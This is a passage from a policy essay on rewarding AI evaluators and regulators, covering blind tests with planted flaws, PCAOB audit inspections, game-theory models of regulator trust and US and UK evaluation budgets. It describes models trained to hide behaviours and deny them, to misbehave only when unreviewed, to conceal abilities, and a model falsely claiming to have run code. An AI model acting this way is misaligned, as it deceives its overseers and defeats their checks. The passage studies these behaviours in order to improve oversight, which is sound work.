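AuditBench shows that researchers can build many such tests. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and the researchers trained them not to confess. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Even that figure is generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, while a real evaluator that named ten possible flaws would mostly be raising false alarms.

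The score also depends on how the examiner planted the flaw. When the researchers had trained models on documents describing the flaw, the agent found it in up to 87% of attempts using its best tool. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. A detection rate from one set of planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to how often an evaluator would find natural ones, though it can still help to compare evaluators who take the same test.

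A planted flaw may also barely show in the model's behaviour, so an evaluator that misses it may still have done competent work. The examiner has to confirm that the flaw appears before using it to judge an evaluator. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) filtered the AuditBench models by how clearly each one displayed its planted behaviour, and used seven in its experiments.

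Evaluators must not know which model is the test. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (Aobdia and Petacchi) examines large accounting firms' checks on their own audits. Staff could often predict which audits the firm would inspect, put more effort into those, and got better ratings as a result. AI evaluators would do the same if the test model were obviously smaller or older than the models they usually evaluate. A convincing test therefore needs a current frontier model and the developer's help in altering it.

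A single test is weak evidence of an evaluator's skill, because an evaluator that detects 60% of planted flaws will fail 40% of the time. Suppose government gives each evaluator ten tests and passes those that find at least five flaws. It would wrongly fail about 17% of evaluators that detect 60% of flaws and wrongly pass about 15% of those that detect 30%. Paying in proportion to the score would be fairer than taking everything back after one failure. Government should also include models with no planted flaw, to catch evaluators that protect themselves by calling every system unsafe.

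Blind tests could even make the bounty workable. Ordinary bounties stop paying out when companies behave well, but government can keep planting flaws in tests, so a good evaluator can earn the bounty however safe its real clients are. If one job in ten is a test, the calculation is the same as for companies that don't know about their own flaws, and a bounty of 16.7 cost gaps covers the cost of good work. Government also has to pay for making the tests.

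### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

An employee can reveal things that the company never showed the evaluator, such as an untested internal model or a result that someone removed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests paying whistleblowers for this, since an evaluator can't easily prove that it has seen everything. The information might arrive before release or years later. California already protects employees of frontier developers who report problems. An evaluator's own staff would need protection too, because they are the most likely to know that colleagues skipped tests.

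If the company hid evidence, it is usually at fault, but the government should still ask whether the evaluator ignored obvious signs of concealment.

Outside researchers can keep testing a system for as long as it is available. Kane and colleagues describe a large search in which Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model anyone can download, claim to have run code when it had not. Such discoveries can come months after an evaluation, and the researchers may have had far more time and computing power than the evaluator.

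Outside researchers also can't test every system. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Government will therefore learn of more missed problems in downloadable models than in closed ones, and outside research will reveal almost none in models that a company uses only internally. An evaluator that wanted to get away with poor work would look for clients with closed models. Legal protection for good-faith research would narrow the gap between open and closed models.

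### How inspectors check financial auditors

The United States has checked financial auditors this way for more than twenty years. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

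PCAOB inspectors choose some audits at random but most because they look risky. In 2025, they reviewed parts of 64 Deloitte audits, with 48 picked for risk, 12 at random and 4 for special topics, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). They found serious deficiencies in three, all picked for risk. The board warns that the 64 audits are not a representative sample. The 12 random audits are too few to give a reliable estimate of the firm's overall deficiency rate, since even if 22% of Deloitte's audits were deficient, 12 random picks would all be clean about 5% of the time.

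The four largest audit firms had serious deficiencies in 26% of inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), by the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer, puts the odds that the latest fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Kramer suspects the regulator has become more lenient, because the government had replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but he admits this is speculation.

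*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, two smaller firms, in the same year, so inspectors were evidently still finding problems at some firms. This is consistent with a real improvement at the four largest firms, but also with Kramer's worry that inspectors are lenient towards the firms with the most political influence.

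Research on whether inspections improve audits is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* noted that earlier studies had generally found little evidence that inspections improved audits in the United States. But Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* found that auditors worked harder after inspectors criticised them, including on other audits by the same office or partner. *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?* (Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang, 2023) found that offices of large firms improved after the PCAOB took action against another office of the same firm. These two studies suggest that an inspector can influence far more audits than it examines.

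However, Aobdia found that effort and quality fell on audits that had passed inspection. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* explains that an audit that passes is less likely to be inspected again the following year. An AI regulator should keep some chance of an immediate second check, even for evaluators that have just done well.

Auditors may also be able to guess where inspectors will look. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* used public data to predict which audits the board would inspect, and its predictions closely matched a list of actual inspections at KPMG. The board seemed to rely heavily on obvious warning signs, such as a company changing its auditor. The audits predicted to be inspected were no more likely than others to be followed by corrections to the company's accounts.

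The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspectors should focus more on firms' systems of quality control and use individual audits to confirm how those systems work. He also promised to make inspections less predictable. Focusing on quality control may suit accounting, but an AI regulator that did so too early could read evaluators' procedures instead of checking whether the evaluators can find problems.

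### Deterrence or blindness

Reported problems can fall because there are fewer problems or because inspectors find fewer of them. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) expresses the reported rate as the true rate of deficiencies times the chance that inspectors detect and report them. If a quarter of audits are deficient and inspectors report 80% of those, the reported rate is 20%. It would fall to 8% if the share of deficient audits dropped to a tenth, or if that share stayed the same and inspectors reported only 32% of the deficient audits.

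The reported rate alone can't separate these explanations, so government has to measure one of the two factors independently. For AI evaluators, it can do this with blind tests that use planted flaws. If evaluators keep finding most of the planted flaws but report few in real systems, companies have probably become safer. If evaluators are also finding fewer of the planted flaws, they are probably getting worse at finding flaws in general. The tests have to stay equally difficult from year to year, which means updating them as models change.

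As a second check, government would have its best specialists thoroughly examine a random sample of real systems, including some that had passed evaluation. If the specialists also found little, deterrence would be the better explanation of why the evaluator found little. The sample has to be random because a regulator that inspects only suspicious systems can't tell how common flaws are in the rest.

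Bova et al. also point out that if evaluation works and serious incidents become rare, regulators may start judging evaluators on how well they spot minor problems. That makes sense only if the methods that find minor problems also find the dangerous ones.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Government can't rely on incidents to reveal misses that very rarely lead to catastrophe. If one missed flaw in a hundred ever caused a visible disaster, and government had no other source, m would be 1%. The payment would then have to exceed 100 cost gaps, or roughly $14 million to $36 million per company, and recovering it after a catastrophe would do little to make up for the harm.

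A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence of how good the evaluators are. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 1% with good evaluators and 3% with bad ones. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 90% with good evaluators and 74% with bad ones, so officials could easily mistake bad evaluators for good ones.

For these risks, government has to rely on near misses, repeat tests and planted flaws. A test doesn't have to involve real danger. For instance, a developer could train a model to hide its skill at an obscure puzzle, to check whether evaluators can tell that it is hiding an ability. Evaluators who pass might not notice a hidden ability to design weapons, so examiners should vary both the ability and how the model hides it.

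### What counts as a miss

Evaluators will sometimes miss a flaw because nobody yet knows how to find it. Kane and colleagues, for example, trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks exposed the bad behaviour no more often in these models than in normal ones.

A new method retrains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour hidden learns it faster than one that doesn't. This difference separated the flawed models from the normal ones, but the evaluator has to suspect the right behaviour and be able to retrain the model. It would be unfair to punish an evaluator for missing a behaviour if it had used the standard attacks before anyone published the new method.

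The PCAOB's rule is a good starting point. Under that rule, an audit is deficient if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it issued the report, whether or not the accounts were wrong. Similarly, an AI evaluator should lose its payment if it declared a system safe based on tests it never ran, even if the system turned out to be safe.

When a flaw comes to light, government should first confirm that it was present in the version the evaluator tested, which means keeping a copy of that version. It should then ask whether a competent evaluator with the same access, budget and methods would probably have found the flaw. To test this, it could give the stored copy to several other evaluators under those conditions and see how many find the flaw. The standard should also match the work that government paid for. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest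 involves a few weeks of testing through an API, in which an evaluator is unlikely to uncover deliberate deception by the company.

Because this rule protects evaluators who use established methods, it gives them less reason to invent better ones, which the vigilant payment is partly meant to encourage. Government could pay a separate reward for new methods that expose flaws others missed, and set a date after which evaluators have to use them. It shouldn't rush to require the method of Kane and colleagues, who have not yet compared it with alternatives in a realistic audit.

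Judging evaluators by the evidence they held also encourages them to collect paperwork. An evaluator could run every recognised test and file the results without considering what those tests overlook. Blind tests with unfamiliar flaws are the best protection against this, because more paperwork doesn't help an evaluator find those flaws.

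## Rewarding public regulators for their record

Officials at a government agency can't pocket the savings from skipping an expensive test, so taking money back from the agency doesn't hurt them the way it would hurt the owner of a private firm. Lax work mainly gives them an easier life, with fewer arguments with companies and ministers. Government can still reward good work through the agency's budget, its staff's pay, its leaders' careers and its reputation, which is the incentive game theorists have studied most.

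### Users, companies and regulators

*Trust AI regulation*, by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, models a game between a user, an AI company and a regulator. The user decides whether to adopt the company's system, and the company decides whether to develop it safely, at an extra cost of 0.5. The regulator decides whether to enforce the rules, at a cost of 0.5 or 5 depending on how hard the technology is to check.

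If the user adopts the system, the company and the regulator each receive a payoff of 4. The regulator's payoff could come from a tax on AI sales, for example. A safe system is worth 4 to the user, and an unsafe one is worth 0.8 or −0.4, depending on the risk. An enforcing regulator punishes an unsafe company, which reduces the company's payoff by 1.5 and the regulator's by 0.5.

With these payoffs, the regulator always earns more by not enforcing. Raising the fine on companies doesn't change this, because the regulator doesn't receive the fine.

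The paper's first remedy is for government to reward regulators that do a good job. But in the paper's payoffs, a regulator gets this reward only for catching an unsafe company whose system people use, so the reward is a bounty. The table shows what a regulator earns when enforcement costs 0.5 and the reward is 2.

| Companies are | Enforces, no reward | Enforces, with reward | Doesn't enforce, users adopt anyway | Doesn't enforce, users stay away |
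|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, enforcement pays when

share of users who adopt × share of companies that are unsafe × (reward − cost of punishing) > cost of enforcing

With the numbers in the table and every user adopting, enforcement is profitable for regulators only when more than a third of companies are unsafe. When fewer are, regulators stop enforcing. Companies then stop taking precautions, which makes enforcement profitable again. In the paper's simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely. Bounties cause the same problem for private evaluators.

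The bounty is most reliable when it does little to make companies safer. If the fine is smaller than the cost of precautions, companies stay unsafe, and regulators can collect rewards for catching them indefinitely. But if unsafe systems harm users, people stop adopting AI before enforcement takes hold, and regulators have no companies left to catch.

The 2024 preprint also lists a stable outcome in which companies take precautions even though no regulator enforces them. This outcome is not stable under the preprint's own equations, because a company that dropped its precautions would save 0.5 and face no fine.

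### Trust that depends on the record

The second remedy relies on users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce then earns 0 instead of 4, as in the last column of the table. Enforcement pays when

share of users who adopt × [income + share of unsafe companies × (reward − cost of punishing)] > cost of enforcing

If all companies are safe and all users trust good regulators, this simplifies to income exceeding the cost of enforcing. At a cost of 0.5, the regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing and nothing otherwise. At a cost of 5, it would lose 1 by enforcing.

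*Trust AI regulation* reports simulations of 100 users, 100 companies and 100 regulators, with results consistent with this. When the cost of enforcement is low, conditional trust leads to safe development and wide adoption, whatever the size of the government's reward. When enforcement costs 5, safe development appears only some of the time, and only if the reward is large and unsafe AI still benefits users somewhat. If unsafe AI harms users, they never adopt it.

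Conditional trust works much like a vigilant payment, because under both an enforcing regulator earns income even when there is nothing to catch. Under conditional trust, however, users withhold that income when they know the regulator isn't enforcing, whether or not it has missed anything.

Users therefore have to judge how good the regulator is, which is much harder for them than for the companies it tests. Most users of a chatbot have probably never heard of the agency that tested it. But hospitals, banks and government departments could realistically refuse to buy a system unless its regulator has a good record.

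Suppose that a fraction k of users care about the regulator's record and that they learn of poor work with probability m. All the others adopt anyway. Leaving out the bounty, enforcement pays when

k × m × income > cost of enforcing

With an income of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, k × m has to exceed 12.5%. If half of users care and they hear about poor work half the time, k × m is 25%, which is enough unless enforcement costs more than 1. Frontier AI is expensive to test and few of its users follow regulators closely, so reputation among users is probably too weak an incentive by itself.

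The model also understates the harm from unsafe AI. Even in its high-risk case, the harm to a user from an unsafe system is only a tenth of the benefit from a safe one. Users with an enforcing regulator would therefore adopt AI once about 9% of systems were safe. Harm to people who never use the system doesn't affect their decision.

### Who pays for the information

Users could learn about a regulator from journalists and other commentators. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators to the game as a fourth population. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess. Correct recommendations improve its reputation and wrong ones damage it. If every user follows its advice, investigating pays when

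chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

In the main examples, a guess is wrong half the time and a wrong recommendation lowers the commentator's payoff by 1. If investigating itself lowers the payoff by 0.5, any gain from being right justifies investigating. If it lowers the payoff by 5, the gain has to exceed 9.

The outcome also depends on whom the commentators investigate. When they report accurately on regulators, users can reward good enforcement, and the simulations mostly settle on safe companies and active regulators. If they instead report accurately on companies, users avoid unsafe systems without a regulator's help. The regulator then receives its payoff of 4 from every safe system whether or not it enforces, so it stops enforcing.

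Balabanova and colleagues take the second result to mean that the media can substitute for regulation. That may work for faults that a reporter can demonstrate, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. But a reporter can't test whether an unreleased frontier system could help design a weapon, and would have to rely on the same evaluators who can disappear in the model.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no regulator, where users choose between a free source of information that is right half the time and a better one that costs money. If everyone follows the better source, being safe pays when (2q − 1) × the value of a sale exceeds the cost of precautions, where q is the source's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, safety pays if precautions cost less than half the value of a sale, while at 50% companies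 have no reason to take any. Safe development also collapses if the better source is too expensive. Once all companies are safe, a user does better by adopting everything and no longer paying for the better source.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern when users deal with a company repeatedly and can pay to check on it. In the model, a safe system is worth 4 to the user, and the fine for unsafe development is too small to deter companies by itself. When checks cost little, companies become safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety cycles up and down because users stop checking once companies behave well. At a cost of 1, companies become unsafe and users eventually stop using AI. In a second set of simulations, users learn by trial and error, and some keep checking from habit or to experiment. Safety then survives at a cost of 1 but collapses at 2.

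Every user benefits when someone else checks the regulator, so each has a reason to leave the checking to others. Government therefore has to pay for at least some of these checks and publish the results for free.

### Language models in the officials' place

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, the company and the regulator. They told the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large (both now old), the payoffs and asked each player to choose. One model played all three roles in each game, and the players could not communicate. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the risk to users, the reward for catching unsafe companies and whether trust was conditional. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

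In the one-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. With GPT-4o, users became more trusting, companies safer and regulators more active, even when enforcement was expensive. With Mistral Large, users stayed away, companies were unsafe and regulators did nothing, even when enforcement was cheap and the theory predicts success.

Over ten rounds without conditional trust, companies and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and then became less so, while those played by Mistral Large became less cooperative at first and then recovered. In another test, Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, such as making the regulator strict or lenient. With conditional trust and low enforcement costs, most of these games ended with no trust, safety or enforcement.

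The researchers don't report in the main text how many times they repeated each condition, so it is hard to tell small differences from chance. They ran the games on software that *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested by repeating each game ten times. Those tests used four language models and simpler two-player games, and the results changed with the model, its assigned personality and the language of the instructions.

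Balabanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play one round of their four-player game. The regulators mostly chose not to enforce. A sample prompt in the paper suggests why. It lists 16 outcomes with their payoffs, and enforcing earns the regulator less whatever the other players choose, so not enforcing is the correct choice in that game. This is weak evidence about how officials behave, since they never see their incentives laid out like this and may enforce simply because the law requires it.

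Language models also differ from people in measurable ways. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o played standard bargaining and trust games over fifty sessions. GPT-4o's estimated dislike of being better off than the other player was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found large differences among them, so newer models don't seem to be converging on one way of playing, human or otherwise.

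These simulations can help predict how AI agents would behave if an agency let them make enforcement decisions. They could also reveal that a written incentive scheme is easy to misread. They can't show how officials would weigh a bonus against their careers, their team's loyalty or pressure from a minister.

### What an agency stands to lose

The evolutionary models also fit a single national agency poorly. In these models, regulators improve by copying more successful ones, and unsuccessful approaches disappear. But a country usually has one main agency for testing frontier AI, with no domestic rival to copy or to take over its work. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that existing models of AI development leave out much of the social context, including the incentives within institutions.

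Cutting the agency's budget after a failure could make the next failure more likely. Suppose an agency detects 60% of dangerous flaws and its detection rate falls in proportion to its staff. If the government cuts the staff by a quarter after a miss, the rate falls to 45%, and the chance of missing the next flaw rises from 40% to 55%. Cutting the remaining staff by another quarter raises it to 66%. The detection rate could fall even further, because the best specialists would probably leave first to join AI companies that want to hire them.

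If a private evaluator fails, its specialists can move to a competitor that takes over its clients, but the public loses specialists' work altogether when they leave a national agency for AI companies.

Government can avoid this by protecting the testing budget and attaching rewards to something else. The rewards may not need to be large, since officials don't profit personally from skipping tests.

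### Paying staff for results

The best experiments on performance pay in government come from tax collection. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) randomly assigned 482 property tax units in Punjab, Pakistan, to one of three bonus schemes or to a control group. One scheme gave staff an average of 30% of the revenue they collected above a benchmark. The other two also based bonuses on taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments.

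After two years, units with bonuses collected about 10% more tax than the control group, and their revenue had grown 46% faster. But most of the increase came from a small number of properties that the collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no extra tax and reported paying higher bribes. The bonus strengthened the collectors' bargaining position, because an owner had to offer them more not to reassess a property.

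AI evaluators who earned a bonus for each problem they reported would gain similar leverage. A company could offer them something worth more than the bonus, such as a future job, to leave a problem out. Safety is also much harder to measure than tax revenue. A bonus for each problem reported would be another bounty, and a bonus for having no incidents would reward evaluators for luck.

Blind tests with planted flaws are a better measure. Government could score whole teams on them, which would give colleagues a reason to help each other. If a tenth of the technical allowance at Britain's AI Security Institute depended on the results, each specialist could lose at most about £7,000, and the institute's testing budget would not be affected. That sum is too small to outweigh a job offer from an AI company, so the institute would still need rules on conflicts of interest.

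Agencies can reward good performance with benefits other than money. *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) reports a two-year experiment with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab. Letting inspectors choose their next posting in order of performance increased the annual growth rate of tax revenue by 30 to 41%. An agency that evaluates AI systems could give its best teams first choice of projects or extra computing time for their own research. Specialists who accept lower pay to work in government may value these more than a small bonus.

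### Leaders, reviews and budgets

Replacing an agency's head after serious neglect puts pressure on the person who sets priorities and leaves the specialists in place. But a dangerous flaw may come to light years after the evaluation, when someone else is in charge. Politicians may also want to dismiss a head for being too strict. A fixed term, with dismissal only for documented neglect, would give the head some protection against this.

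Published performance reviews would help users, companies and legislators judge the agency. A review could report how many planted flaws the agency found, which systems it tested before release, and how often a second evaluator found something the agency had missed. *Trust AI regulation* recommends a public register of AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system. It also suggests that evaluators register their planned experiments in advance, which would make it harder to quietly drop a difficult test. The details of some tests would have to remain secret.

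The reviewer needs technical skill and independence from both the agency and the minister in charge. An ordinary government auditor could check whether the agency had spent its money properly but would need outside specialists to judge its tests. If the agency chose the reviewer, it could look for a lenient one, as AI companies can.

Budget growth is an unreliable reward for a good record because legislators often give an agency more money after a disaster, on the grounds that it was short of staff. An agency that prevents disasters may seem to need less. Tying the budget to AI sales, as in the three-player model, doesn't solve this if people keep buying AI whatever the agency does, because the agency's income then grows even when it tests nothing. It would be safer to base the basic budget on the number and difficulty of the systems to be tested, and let only the extra money for new projects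 depend on the reviews.

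## Funding and staffing a government evaluator

An agency with a protected testing budget still needs enough money for long enough to build a team. Suppose it takes six months to recruit a specialist, who then needs another three to learn the agency's tools. A one-year grant pays six months' salary for three months of full work. A three-year budget pays 30 months' salary for 27 months of full work, so each month of full work costs a little over half as much. Few people with a secure job at an AI company would also be willing to leave it for a one-year post.

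One-year funding suits a project with a clear end, such as a report on one model. It can also pay for a set of tests, but the people who could keep those tests hard enough as models improve leave when the grant ends. To keep a team, an agency needs several years of funding, pay not too far below what its specialists could earn elsewhere, computing power and regular access to new models. If one of these is missing, much of the spending on the others is wasted. For example, specialists who have no new models to test have little reason to stay, even if they are paid well.

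*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that government should start early because recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years. It recommends holding off on strict rules for now and spending an "almost unlimited amount" on the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock would accept even a 95% chance of wasting the money, because they see a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

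The argument about delay is convincing even to someone who expects much less from AI. The argument for almost unlimited spending is weaker because few people can do this work. A sudden increase in one agency's budget might mostly move specialists from one evaluator to another.

### The American centre's budget

The main American evaluator began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions from Congress for fiscal 2026, which gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. The centre therefore had no guaranteed minimum, unlike NIST's AI work as a whole.

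The think tank IFP also counts a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brought the centre's funding for 2026 to about $15 million. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and unless something replaced the loan, the centre lost a third of its funding.

Larger figures are under discussion. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately each year.

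The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason for the low figure: a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the cap stays, a larger budget might not let the centre hire many more of the people it needs most.

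A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year, but only for 2027 to 2029. It would also let the centre charge fees to large frontier developers and pay critical technical experts above the normal federal pay scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Transformer reported in July that the draft had little chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws.

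The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill gives NIST $1.1 billion, but the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no figure for the centre. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The centre therefore has to recruit for long-term work without knowing its budget for the current fiscal year.

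NIST could give the centre more money without a new law. IFP estimates that the agency's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Another $10 million for the centre would take about 1.3% of that flexible money, though Congress limits how far agencies can move funds between programmes. IFP also suggests using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, which could pay for equipment but is poorly suited to salaries.

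IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects. This money would be more flexible, but some of it could come from the AI companies that the centre tests. IFP would keep the centre's core work publicly funded, which seems essential for its findings to be credible.

### What $10 million, $20 million and $100 million buy

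The table estimates what these budgets would buy, using IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each specialist, which covers a salary of $195,200 plus benefits and other employment costs. The estimates include one support worker, at the same cost, for every eight specialists, and add 10% for other overheads. In the first mix, contracts add 10% to the cost of staff and overheads, and computing adds 8%, as IFP assumes. In the second mix, computing takes a quarter of the whole budget.

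The last column shows how many evaluations the computing budget could pay for at $136,000 each, the earlier high estimate, if none of it went to research or trying out new tests.

| Budget and mix | Technical staff | Computing | Costly evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, mostly staff | 20 | $0.7 million | 5 |
| $10 million, more computing | 16 | $2.5 million | 18 |
| $20 million, mostly staff | 39 | $1.4 million | 10 |
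| $20 million, more computing | 31 | $5 million | 37 |
| $100 million, mostly staff | 196 | $6.8 million | 50 |
| $100 million, more computing | 157 | $25 million | 184 |

The second mix, with a fifth fewer specialists and almost four times as much computing, looks better for an agency that mainly runs expensive tests of AI agents. With $10 million and the first mix, 20 specialists could staff about 40 half-year evaluations if they did nothing else, but the computing budget would cover only five costly ones. The first mix makes more sense if developers provide free use of their models, although the agency would then depend on the companies it tests.

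The American centre's $10 million appropriation is very little for this work. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the centre's staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, so the centre probably has no more than about 33 people. Employing 30 people at $350,000 each would cost $10.5 million, more than the entire appropriation, before the centre bought any computing.

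IFP costs the centre's tasks one by one and estimates that a limited centre would need $26 million a year, enough to run basic evaluations of new models for the most serious risks. A centre that could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. That includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and following developments in AI.

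The $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes that the centre's tests can run for many years before they need major updates, letting the engineers who built them move to other work. But in 2026, models became too capable for the British institute's hacking tests within months. If tests for other dangers become outdated as quickly, the centre will have to keep paying to develop new ones.

IFP also notes that America would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This is a weak argument for spending more, because a test costs about the same whichever government runs it. The estimates based on tasks are more useful.

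A centre with $100 million would also need years to spend it well. If it started with 20 specialists, hired 40 a year and lost 15% of its team each year, it would have about 115 after three years and fewer than 160 after five. Congress could let the centre carry unspent money into later years, so it would not have to hire weak candidates or sign hurried contracts before the money expired.

### Leadership and reports in 2026

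The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report that also mentions staff departures.

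The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The June House bill would have called it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

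Outsiders can now see much less of the centre's work. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August, Congress began asking why. Transformer's sources say that testing and research continued, so the government still had the expertise. But users, companies and other evaluators could no longer learn from the assessments.

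Testing doesn't guarantee influence over decisions either. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The centre seems to have tested the model involved days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluation had little effect on the outcome. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made the decision among themselves, and a larger testing budget would not have changed that.

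### Britain's institute and its sector regulators

Britain spends much more on its institute than the United States spends on its centre. ABC News puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year. Transformer counts the loan as part of the American funding and says the institute has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million. With roughly 100 employees, the institute has at least $800,000 a year per employee. That is more than twice IFP's figure for the cost of a specialist, so a large part of the budget is probably available for computing, contracts and outside research.

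The UK AI Security Institute promises recruits substantial computing resources and priority access to the best models. It also pays specialists a technical allowance. The head of one of its red teams, which simulate attacks on AI systems, told The Star that companies fix the problems the team reports. People who could earn more elsewhere may value seeing companies act on their findings.

Developers also publish some of the institute's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported problems privately, so the comparison is not a fair measure of skill. But published results give recruits and legislators a reason to think the British institute's work matters.

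Funding for Britain's sector regulators, which oversee fields such as finance and health care, has been much smaller and for other purposes. In February 2024, the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced £10 million to train regulators and help them develop research and practical tools. It mentioned tools for examining AI systems only as an example of what the money might buy. If ten regulators had shared the fund equally, each could have paid about seven specialists for one year at the top of the institute's current pay range, with nothing left for computing.

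In September 2025, the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced another £2.7 million to streamline regulation and bring new technologies to market faster. The energy regulator, Ofgem, would develop an AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy projects, the Civil Aviation Authority would use AI to analyse accident reports, and the nuclear regulator would help its industry use AI to manage dangerous waste. None of these projects tests a frontier system, though the nuclear project could teach the regulator's staff to judge the safety of AI in one setting.

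| British funding | Amount | Main purpose | Does it pay for frontier evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | £100 million initially | Testing new AI models and researching their risks | Yes |
| Fund for regulators, 2024 | £10 million | Skills, research and tools for each sector | Perhaps a little |
| Fund for regulators, 2025 | £2.7 million | Faster approvals and regulators' own use of AI | No |
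| AI Assurance Innovation Fund, announced in 2025 | £11 million | New tools for private firms that check AI systems | Only if the tools work on frontier systems |

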